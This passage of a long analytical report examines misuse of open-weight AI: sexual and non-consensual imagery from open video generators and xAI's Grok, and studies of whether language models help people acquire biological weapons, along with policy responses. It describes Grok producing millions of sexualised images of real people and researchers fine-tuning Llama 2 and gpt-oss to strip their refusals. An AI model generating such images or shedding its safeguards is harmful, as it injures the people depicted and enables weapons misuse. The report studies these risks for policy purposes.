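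On Reddit, Alibaba's Wan 2.x scored 1.39 and Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion 1.04. HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video also had disproportionately large shares of sexual content on some of the sites. The researchers compared these models with a closed one, Grok Imagine, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which had deliberately allowed sexual video. Grok Imagine scored only 0.58 but was popular enough to feature in 12.7% of the sexual discussions, so a low score does not mean little sexual use.

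These scores measure sexual content of every kind. The researchers assumed that NCII would follow the same pattern, because looking for NCII itself would have been unethical and possibly illegal. They also covered only English-language sites.

They then read the ten developers' technical reports and licences to see what each had done to prevent NCII.

- Only Alibaba reported filtering sexual material out of its training data, and gave it one sentence.
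- Only Nvidia, which makes Cosmos, described testing its model for sexual content and CSAM.
- None mentioned safeguards added after training, or a trial period before publishing the weights.
- None reported testing what the model could do after someone had fine-tuned it.
- Five prohibited NCII in their licences, which is unlikely to deter anyone already prepared to break the law.

The researchers wrote to all ten and got one reply, from the developers of CogVideoX, who said briefly that they had done some filtering and testing. Others may also have done more than they published, but outsiders cannot learn which precautions work if developers don't disclose them. For example, Alibaba says it filtered Wan's data, yet Wan was among the generators most strongly associated with sexual content. The filter may have been weak, or users may have undone its effect by fine-tuning, and nobody can tell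 which without more detail.

### Offenders who want to stay offline

Running a model at home is private even if its training data was filtered, and that privacy is a large part of the appeal to people who make CSAM. IWF analysts have seen members of dark-web forums warn each other against cloud services such as Grok Imagine, because a company could log what they do and trace it to them. Some forums ban members who try them. LoRAs work without an internet connection, so they suit these users well.

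The IWF also reports that open models are several months behind the best commercial ones. These offenders accept somewhat worse images in return for anonymity, which is fairly direct evidence that openness itself matters to them. Without open models, some would presumably risk using a closed service, some would go back to older tools, and some might give up.

However, the evidence comes from forums whose members care a great deal about secrecy, and people content to use a commercial service have less reason to be there. In 2025, American companies made tens of thousands of reports about people trying to produce AI CSAM on their services, which suggests that many offenders are less careful. Fear of the police also explains little about a teenager who uses a website to turn a classmate's photograph into a fake nude.

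### Grok and the misuse of closed models

The most serious challenge to blaming open weights came from a closed model, xAI's chatbot Grok. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually, and its account posted the results publicly. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

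In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. They ran two AI classifiers on 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

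The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reached a higher figure of roughly three million sexualised images. Its researchers classed about 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives the total for the period as 4.6 million images. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to the widely quoted estimate of 23,000. Because that count is small, sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

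*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes these as at least 23,000 images of CSAM. That overstates the evidence, because the group counted any picture of someone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, so some of the 23,000 may not meet a legal definition of CSAM. The group's figure of three million also includes pictures of people who may have consented.

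A later study suggests that abuse made up a much smaller share of Grok's output than 65%. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) examined about 50,000 conversations in which people asked Grok for images, and found that roughly 3% produced non-consensual intimate images. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because this study counted conversations instead of individual images and looked specifically for a lack of consent. Even 3% is a great deal of abuse on a service as large as Grok. The study found non-consensual images throughout the period it covered, and the targets were mostly women, not all of them celebrities.

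Mass abuse does not require open weights, and a model is not safe just because it is closed. According to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, the team responsible for preventing major harms from Grok had only two or three people for most of 2025. She believes xAI removed Grok's safeguards or never built them. Someone who wanted a fake nude in January 2026 did not need an open model, which lowers the marginal risk of open models for that kind of user.

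The episode also shows that a closed provider can restrict image generation after release if it chooses to. On 8 January X limited image requests to some paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. A week later X said that nobody could ask Grok's account on X for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Stability AI could not have imposed either restriction on the copies of Stable Diffusion on people's computers.

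xAI used that power only in part. Conger and colleagues found that the new limits did not cover Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images were still on the platform. Regulators at least have a company to pursue, although Vergnolle notes that the European Commission's investigation was still open in December.

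### Is it too late to act?

Even if open weights caused much of the abuse, it might be pointless for developers to withhold weights now, because Stable Diffusion 1.x and its successors are already on a great many hard drives.

The history of Stable Diffusion supports this objection. When Stability AI filtered the training data for version 2.0, dissatisfied users could stay with version 1.x. The filter may have made the new model less useful for abuse without preventing much abuse overall. It also offered Stability AI's customers little benefit, and the researchers who compared the three generations believe the company returned to training on sexual images after the backlash.

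Their main reply is that safeguards can help without stopping everyone. Many of the people who make NCII are teenagers with little technical skill, and having to find an old model and learn to run it may put some of them off. The researchers cite evidence from online piracy, where removing links to pirated films and music from search results increased legal sales by 11–14%, even though determined users could still find free copies. The comparison is loose, because people who can't find a pirated film can buy it instead, while there is no lawful substitute for a fake nude of a classmate. But it shows that small obstacles can change what casual users do.

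A better reply, at least for video, is that old models can't do what new ones can. Stable Diffusion 1.x was already widespread in 2024, but the IWF's count of AI abuse videos did not surge until 2025, when several capable open video generators came out. Nobody could have recalled the old image models by then, but the video generators' developers could still have filtered their training data, tested what fine-tuning would do, or delayed publishing the weights.

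Most of them would have had to do so to make much difference. The four generators that the researchers singled out for disproportionate sexual use came from companies in China, Israel and Britain, and a user who found one too restrictive could have downloaded another.

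## What is the evidence that language models could help cause a biological catastrophe?

Nobody has recorded a biological attack that involved help from a language model, so researchers study parts of the problem. Some have asked teams to write attack plans, others have had novices do laboratory work with harmless substitutes, and AI companies have experts test new models before release.

The results give good reason to worry that models could help with known biological weapons, and more reason than in 2023. But in the largest laboratory trial so far, models did not significantly help novices finish the work, and nobody has tested the steps that would follow.

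### From an answer to mass casualties

For a chatbot's answer to contribute to mass deaths, someone must want that outcome and keep pursuing it. That person needs a workable plan, materials and equipment, and enough laboratory skill to make the biological agent. They must produce enough of it and release it effectively before anyone stops them. The disease must then do great harm despite treatment, vaccines and quarantine.

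Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is roughly the product of the chances of each step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a determined person has a 40% chance of finding a good plan, a 10% chance of getting the materials and a 1% chance of making the agent. The overall chance is then 1 in 2,500. A model that made the plan perfect would raise it to 1 in 1,000, while one that raised the chance of making the agent from 1% to 10% would raise it to 1 in 250. Help matters most at the step where people are most likely to fail, and experts disagree about which step that is.

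MITRE (2024), a non-profit that does research for the US government, argued that most would-be users would lack hands-on knowledge, reagents and equipment. Even if a model describes a technique, the user still needs a laboratory to carry it out. Anthropic treats scarce expertise as the main barrier to developing new kinds of weapon. The two views are partly about different people. A novice is likely to fail at the laboratory work, whereas a well-funded group can buy equipment and hire technicians but may be unable to recruit one of the few specialists who could design a new weapon.

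Pellat, Bommasani and colleagues reviewed the research and argued that a claim about biological risk needs both a sound account of how a model would add to the danger and a robust test of that account. They found that existing studies are still at an early stage. Some of these researchers work for Mistral and Cohere, companies that publish model weights, but their standard is reasonable. It is also hard to meet, because nobody can ethically test the production or release of a biological agent, so nearly all the evidence is about planning and laboratory work.

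### Early tests of planning

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment with an open model. At a hackathon, participants posed as attackers trying to obtain a virus that had once caused a pandemic. They typed openly malicious requests into two versions of Llama 2, a language model whose weights Meta had published. One version still had its safeguards, and the researchers had fine-tuned the other to remove them. The original mostly refused, while the altered version gave some participants nearly all the key information.

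The hackathon was good evidence that refusals offer little protection once weights are public. But it gave little evidence that the model added danger because, as Kapoor and colleagues pointed out, no group attempted the task with only the internet. Gopal and colleagues still concluded that releasing future, more capable models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents, however well developers safeguarded those models. The hackathon tested only the part of this forecast about safeguards.

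*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), published by the research institute RAND in January 2024, compared attack plans that teams playing the attackers wrote with and without a language model. According to Walsh (2024), who reviewed the study for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 15 teams of three each planned for one of four scenarios. All could use the internet, and in each scenario two teams also had a chatbot, a different one for each team. A summary by AI CERTs, a training company, adds that teams had up to 80 hours and that judges scored the plans for feasibility on a nine-point scale. Plans written with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than those written without one.

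With so few teams, one unusually good or bad team could produce a difference of that size. RAND wrote only that current models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. Walsh quotes a stronger version, that language models "do not increase the risk", and calls it a possible overstatement because the teams only wrote plans. The stronger version also treats a failure to detect a difference as proof that there was none, and 15 teams are too few to prove that.

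OpenAI published its own comparison in the same month, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), based on tests with biology experts and students. GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in the accuracy of their answers, too small to be conclusive. OpenAI was assessing its own product, though it did not use the result to declare it safe.

Both comparisons measured written work and used models from 2023 or earlier, which are very weak by current standards. The comparisons are useful as history and as examples of how to run a control group, but they provide little evidence about the danger today.

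### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A better test would have people do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They worked in a laboratory near Boston for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

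Participants received safety training and a short course on using language models, but no scientific instruction. They worked alone on five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless substitute. The study mainly measured how many participants completed the three central tasks, which were keeping cells alive, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Staff judging the samples did not know who had used a model.

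| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| What the researchers had assumed | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| What experts and skilled forecasters had predicted | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Completed the cell task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Completed the cell task, among regular attenders | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The models made no significant difference on the main question. Experts had expected more than a quarter of the people with access to models to succeed, but only one in twenty did.

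So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If models had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time. The ratio between the two groups' success rates was 0.79, with a range of uncertainty from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a large reduction to more than a doubling.

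The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit. People with models did better on four of the five tasks, but the difference came close to statistical significance only on the cell task, where it was significant among regular attenders. The group with models also completed that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also pooled all five tasks in a statistical analysis and estimated that a language model would multiply a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate deserves less weight than the main result because the range includes no effect and the team devised the analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

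How people used the models helps to explain the small effect. Models gave workable instructions for routine procedures but often got the DNA task wrong, proposing incorrect sequences and materials that a novice could not recognise as wrong. People who used the models more did no better on the cell task. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them increasingly believed they were at a disadvantage.

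More than half of the novices completed the cell task with only the internet, although specialists had expected it to be hard because it depends on skills that people usually learn from a mentor. Assembling the DNA and producing the virus were harder. Much of the difficulty in assembling the DNA came from problems of design and analysis, which better models could plausibly fix, so the trial is less reassuring about future models than its main result suggests.

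A real attacker would face obstacles that the trial removed. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine the parts into one project. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and study at home, which participants were not allowed to do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, was one of the trial's funders, had a seat on the advisory board and influenced parts of the design. The outside registration of the plan and the blind judging limit how much its involvement could have affected the result.

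The usual objection to the trial is that its models are out of date. Participants did most of their work with models released before July 2025, and GPT-5 became available only in the sixth week. Hong and colleagues agree, noting that newer tools built for biology make far fewer errors in analysing sequences. They warn against using their figures to estimate the worst that a frontier model could do. The trial cannot show how novices would fare with the models of late 2026.

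### Why developers act on capabilities they cannot confirm

AI companies have added protections without waiting for a trial to show a large effect. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than any of its earlier models had. The company wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. Its policy requires added protections when a model reaches a threshold for dangerous capability, or when testing cannot establish that the model is far enough below the threshold. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Opus 4 describes the tests, which included virology problems, reviews by experts and trials in which people planned how to acquire a weapon. Afterward, the company still could not rule out that the model would meaningfully help a would-be attacker.

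Opus 4 was one of the models that participants used in the laboratory trial that summer. The trial does not show that Anthropic was wrong to add safeguards, because its result could not exclude a doubling of success, which would be meaningful help. But the decision to add them is not evidence that the model was dangerous, since Anthropic was acting on uncertainty, and a company that does so may add safeguards well before there is proof of any danger.

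OpenAI reasoned in a similar way, saying it was not acceptable to "wait and see" whether an attack happened before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company expected successors of its o3 model to reach the "high" risk class in its own safety framework. NTI's *Risky Business* describes how OpenAI later put ChatGPT Agent, a system that browses the web and carries out long tasks, in that class for biology.

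Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, obtain and use a known kind of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the rare specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new kind.

Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having reached the lower threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports only modest differences from Claude Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier, and the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 gives the fuller reasoning. In the summary of the Mythos 5.1 card, the company judges that the model has the lower-threshold capabilities. In the detailed assessment, whose wording fits the evidence better, it finds this difficult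 to say "with full confidence" and writes that earlier models were "conservatively treated" as having them.

Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology exam where experts average 0.22, and it passed Anthropic's threshold on two long planning tasks. But models had already done well on such exams before the laboratory trial found little benefit for novices. Anthropic plans to drop another of its automated tests because designs that score well on it may not work.

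The experts who worked with Mythos 5.1 were more mixed in their assessments. Biologists gave it a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means that it saved an expert meaningful time and 4 means that it offered insight few people in the world could. Two chemists rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Reviewers praised its grasp of logistics and the scientific literature, but they also found guesses presented as figures and errors of scale. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such errors, while others carried them forward. Novices in the laboratory trial also had trouble catching errors made by earlier models.

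Anthropic's testers also ran a defensive exercise in which biologists, each paired with someone skilled in using language models, planned how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Graders could not reliably distinguish the work of teams with a plant-disease specialist from that of teams without one. This suggests that models can narrow a gap in expertise, at least in planning. But there were only five teams and all of them used a model, so the exercise cannot establish how much models narrow that gap.

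### The higher threshold

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's detailed review, quotes the main findings. In a 16-hour exercise, 27 of 32 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often exaggerated how new its ideas were.

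Those figures indicate that the tool saves a lot of time but still lacks good judgment. The participants' statements and the graders' estimates are opinions, because nobody did the same work without a model for comparison.

Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but complains that the company has not said what result would have changed it. He also doubts that such tests would catch a sudden improvement in advance, because each model looks only slightly better than the previous one, and someone may later find a way around the weaknesses that kept a model below the threshold.

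Anthropic has also changed its threshold for novel weapons. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies, the earlier wording was about assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new wording requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new threshold looks harder to reach, because a model could greatly help a moderately resourced team without replacing a world-leading specialist. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the "updated threshold" among the year's policy changes.

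### What this implies for open models

Most of this evidence comes from closed models. OpenAI tested GPT-4, the novices used closed models, and Anthropic does not publish its models' weights. Gopal and colleagues did test an open model, but a very old one. OpenAI also tested its own open models before releasing them in 2025.

The results from closed models matter for open weights because developers contain the risk with measures that depend on keeping the weights private. Anthropic, for example, uses classifiers to check conversations as they happen, vets users who want fewer restrictions, and secures the weights against theft. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model offered to everyone as Fable, with strong biology safeguards, and to approved organisations as Mythos, with fewer.

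The best open models trail the best closed ones by months rather than years, and Opus 4 is now a year and a half old. If open models have improved at biology as much as they have in general, some have probably passed Opus 4's level, at which Anthropic could no longer rule out that a model would help novices. They may still be less capable than the best closed models of late 2026.

The laboratory trial gives a rough idea of how much such open models can help a novice, because its organisers had the safety classifiers switched off. The models seemed to help modestly with some tasks, and very few participants finished the work. Stronger open models would presumably help more, and nobody in the trial used a version specially trained for the purpose. A similar trial with a current open model, fine-tuned to remove its refusals, would be much more informative than another exam score.

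### What the absence of attacks shows

The absence of a biological catastrophe in the four years since ChatGPT's release is very weak evidence that the fear was exaggerated, because such events are rare.

If attacks happen independently at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). Suppose that models have made a catastrophic attack likely about once in fifty years, which would be a terrible rate. The chance of seeing none in four years would still be about 92%, compared with 100% if models posed no danger. Four years without an attack is therefore only weak evidence that models are safe. Someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should now put the dangerous one at 48%.

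By the same formula, four years with no events make rates above roughly 0.75 a year implausible at the usual 95% standard. People who expected chatbots to bring frequent biological attacks were wrong, or at least early. But nobody can tell from the record whether to expect one attack in ten years or one in a thousand, and even the lower rate could matter a great deal if the expected death toll were high enough.

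Models in 2023 were too weak for that year's record to be much evidence about the risk, and the leading closed models have had extra biological safeguards since 2025. The absence of attacks could mean that the models are not very useful to attackers, that the safeguards work, or that hardly anyone has tried.

Failed attempts and arrests would be more informative, since there should be many of them for every success. But investigators would have to establish that a suspect had used a model and that it had helped. Someone using an open model at home might leave no record with any company, which also makes abuse from open image models hard to count. Image abuse is so common, however, that researchers found it within a year anyway. A similar lack of reports about image abuse after four years would have been strong evidence that the danger was small.

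## Did biological risk in fact count for more in release decisions?

Biological risk counted for more than sexual imagery when governments and companies chose which open models to worry about and what to test them for. It had much less effect on what they published, since developers kept releasing capable language models anyway.

Five cases from 2023 to 2026 bear on this question: an American executive order and the report that followed it, a European code of practice, an OpenAI release, an industry letter, and Anthropic's reply to that letter. How much a harm counted in such cases depends on whether someone only named it or also measured it before release, and on whether the result could have stopped the release.

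### The American order and the NTIA report

President Biden's October 2023 executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, used the term "dual-use foundation model" for the models that most concerned officials. Such a model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters and be useful in a wide range of contexts. It also had to be good at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy, or public health or safety, or be easy to modify to become so. The order gave three examples: helping non-experts make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception.

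The list was open-ended, so a lawyer could have argued that mass production of abuse images also threatens public safety. But the argument would have failed because Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 860 million parameters, and SDXL, with about three billion, were too small to meet the size requirement.

Biden's executive order addressed sexual abuse imagery, but it went further on biological risk by having officials consider controls on publishing models. Its section on synthetic content required the Commerce Department to report on tools for labelling and detecting AI-made material, and for preventing generative AI from producing child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate imagery. The section on weapons, which had "a particular focus on biological weapons", required the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways of regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication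 or use of risky models.

The order also asked for a report on open weights, but only those of dual-use foundation models. NTIA, the telecommunications agency, wrote it after receiving 332 public comments. The report's main discussion of sexual imagery is in the chapter *Societal Risks and Well-Being*, which lists CSAM and NCII first among the social harms. The agency found that people were already using open models to make both. It judged that these models increased the risk compared with closed models and older technology, because a user could fine-tune one with only a set of pictures and then produce unlimited material at almost no cost.

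That finding was firmer than NTIA's findings on other social harms. NTIA thought that the large open models of the time might not make political deepfakes substantially worse, and it called assessments of disinformation mixed. It did overstate one point when it wrote, without giving a figure, that open models generate most CSAM and NCII. It also acknowledged that a closed model produced one of the best-known cases, the fake nudes of Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024.

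But the finding could not easily lead to a restriction, because image models fell below the order's size threshold. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* called this a limitation of its work, since a small image or video model can be very capable.

NTIA did not recommend restricting the large models either. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (NTIA, 2024) concluded that the evidence could not settle whether restrictions were warranted or would ever be. It advised the government to monitor a range of risks and be ready to act if they grew. The accompanying fact sheet (NTIA, 2024) said the government should refrain from restricting the weights of currently available systems. So biological risk helped determine which models the government examined, but it did not lead the government to keep any of them off the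 internet.

President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. A newer order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to their most advanced models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the cybersecurity provisions do not require licensing or advance clearance. Because the arrangement is voluntary, the government cannot use it to block a release over biological risk or sexual abuse. American officials now emphasise the danger of hacking instead.

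### How CSAM moved through the drafts of the European code

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that make the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Following a voluntary Code of Practice is one way to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted the Code, producing versions in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025 before the final text of 10 July 2025 (Freshfields, *The Final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

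The early drafts treated violations of fundamental rights as a systemic risk, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. In the third draft, the drafters moved these violations from the core list to an appendix of risks for "potential consideration", which now also included CSAM and NCII. Companies still had to assess the risks in the core list.

Sixteen organisations and individuals, including the children's charity 5Rights, protested to the European Commission that a company could now choose which of these risks to look for (*Civil society's urgent warning*, 5Rights Foundation, Ada Lovelace Institute and others, 2025). If it chose not to look for CSAM, outside assessors would have no reason to examine that risk, and businesses building on the model might learn nothing about it.

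The drafters had offered three reasons for the change, and the signatories answered each.

One reason was that the drafters wanted to make compliance easy by following safety frameworks that many companies already used. The signatories replied that only one of those frameworks made a meaningful attempt to address human rights and child abuse material. This is a strong reply, because a code based on the companies' frameworks also copies their priorities. If developers had concentrated on weapons and hacking, the code would too.

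The drafters also argued that rights violations arise mostly in finished products, so the businesses that build those products should deal with them. The signatories answered that the way a company trains a model also affects these risks, and that the Act makes the company responsible for them whatever duties others have. For open image models, the signatories have the better argument, because the developer chooses the training images and there may be no later business to regulate if an offender runs the model at home.

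The drafters' last reason was legal, and it was stronger than the others. They held that a systemic risk must come from a model's "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The signatories pointed out that the Act also names fundamental rights, and that members of the European Parliament and other legislators who had negotiated it rejected this narrow reading. But the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to high-impact capabilities, and people can make CSAM with a fairly small and old image generator.

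The final text of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a compromise. It names CSAM and NCII among the examples that companies must draw on when they list the risks their model could pose. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes this identification of risks as an obligation for signatories. But four other risks are on a fixed list that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation.

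A company must therefore consider CSAM but can still conclude that it is not a systemic risk of its model. Some features listed in the code fit image abuse well, such as harm that spreads quickly or is very hard to reverse, but these are only contributing factors. The link to high-impact capabilities is essential.

Before putting a model on the market, a signatory compares each systemic risk with limits it set in advance. A bad result on biological weapons could therefore delay or stop a release, while CSAM could do so only if the company had itself listed it as a systemic risk. These duties would probably not apply to most image generators, because they are not among the most advanced general-purpose models.

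### What OpenAI tested before publishing weights

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could before the release.

The OpenAI team tried what an attacker might do with technical skill, good data and a computing budget of over a million dollars. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, then trained separate versions to be good at biology and at hacking.

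OpenAI tracks three kinds of severe danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. The team left the third out of its worst-case training because the model was far from dangerous in that area and a little extra training was unlikely to change that. The team also did no worst-case training for sexual content.

The biology version scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, and lower than o3 on the other internal tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "high" danger level, at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. In outside tests with the non-profit SecureBio, the biology version did about as well as o3. It scored roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open model, when both could search the web.

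OpenAI also asked how much its release would add to what other open models could already do. While the team was still testing, Chinese developers released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that these models were good enough at biology that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art. Wallace and colleagues still thought gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability. They write that their results contributed to the decision to release.

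This is the clearest of the five cases in which biological risk mattered. OpenAI measured the risk under demanding conditions, and the result could plausibly have changed the decision. But comparing each release with the last one lets risk build up gradually, as Bengio and colleagues warned.

Outside reviewers examined OpenAI's methods more closely than its release decision. OpenAI asked SecureBio, the AI evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the work. It acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as most urgent. METR (2025) looked at the biological, chemical and cyber experiments but did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea.

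OpenAI also tested for sexual content, though less severely. It gave the unmodified models requests for several kinds of forbidden text, including sexual content about minors. On the harder of its two sets of conversations, the larger model avoided unsafe answers in 96.7% of the cases involving minors, and the smaller one in 86.6%. These scores do not cover versions modified to remove refusals.

Part of this difference is justified. The gpt-oss models handle only text, so their release could not add to image abuse in the way Stable Diffusion had. A worst-case test for sexual text would have been possible, but omitting it was much less serious than it would have been for an image generator.

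The makers of open video generators are a fairer comparison. Researchers examined ten of these generators three months later, and none of the makers had reported testing a model after fine-tuning. By then a leading language-model company had spent heavily on a worst-case test for biological misuse, but no one had published an equivalent test for the abuse that people were already committing with video models.

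### The industry letter of July 2026

By the summer of 2026, the argument about open weights had become largely about China. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the dispute to Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering action, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of distillation, which here means copying American models by training on their output.

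The letter defending open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, appeared on 24 July with 25 signatories. According to Willison (2026), *Open letters about AI development*, Microsoft organised it, and the number of signatories later reached 235. OpenAI was among those that signed later. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described the two companies as sharing a position against open models.

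Most of the letter is about economics. Its signatories argue that open weights let small firms build on advanced models, put pressure on prices, and free customers from depending on one supplier. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but the only misuse they discuss is hacking. They mention neither biological weapons nor sexual imagery.

The omission of sexual imagery is especially odd because the signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", and few harms from open models are better demonstrated than CSAM and NCII. The first signatories included the image-model maker Black Forest Labs and the hosting site Hugging Face, which would both have known about the problem.

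The companies may not have mentioned image generators because they were opposing restrictions the government was considering on advanced Chinese language models, and had little need to discuss other kinds. They also had no interest in raising the strongest evidence against their own case. Their main argument about safety does not apply well to image abuse. In cybersecurity, a defender can use the same model as an attacker to find weaknesses and fix them. A girl whose classmate makes a fake nude of her is not protected by having the image generator too, although researchers can use open models to build better detectors.

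### Amodei's reply

Anthropic's reply, a post by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, sets out two fears in order of importance.

His greater fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military domination or repression. He thought openness was irrelevant to this, since the most dangerous model might be one a government trained in secret. He also feared that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models would have serious alignment problems, meaning they would pursue aims their developers did not intend. He wrote that open weights could make these dangers worse.

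Amodei does not mention sexual imagery. His main proposal on misuse is mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He spoke favourably of industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. Such an exemption could easily cover the image generators behind most of the abuse, depending on how a law measured capability.

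Biology was especially important in Amodei's reasoning. The letter's signatories had argued that wide access to advanced models helps defenders, and he used biology as his example of why it might not. He worried that a capable model could help someone weaponize a dangerous virus quickly with easily available materials, while vaccines and other defences would take years. He presented this as a concern that testing would have to confirm or rule out.

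His post is therefore the clearest statement among the five cases that biological risk could justify holding back an open model. But biological risk comes second to the fear of authoritarian states in the post, and he lists it beside cyberattacks. He also doesn't say what should happen if a model fails its tests, though mandatory testing would make little sense if the result could never delay a release.

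Some people doubt that safety is the real motive for such proposals. According to Axios, critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say strict rules could protect the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would benefit from limits on free alternatives. This commercial interest is a reason to examine its evidence carefully, but it does not reduce the biological danger.

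### The evidence against the premise

Sexual content affected some developers' decisions well before biological risk became prominent in the debate. OpenAI and Stability AI filtered sexual images out of training data in 2022, and Alibaba and Nvidia later reported precautions with their video generators, so developers could treat sexual content as a problem to fix before release. But Stability AI, Alibaba and Nvidia all published their weights, and nobody has shown that poor results from these precautions would have stopped them.

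Governments have also begun to help. *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a protocol that the institute wrote with Thorn for developers and hosting services. The institute also helped to shape legislation that lets authorised organisations test, under strict conditions, whether a model can produce CSAM. Without such permission, a developer that tested properly might have been breaking the law.

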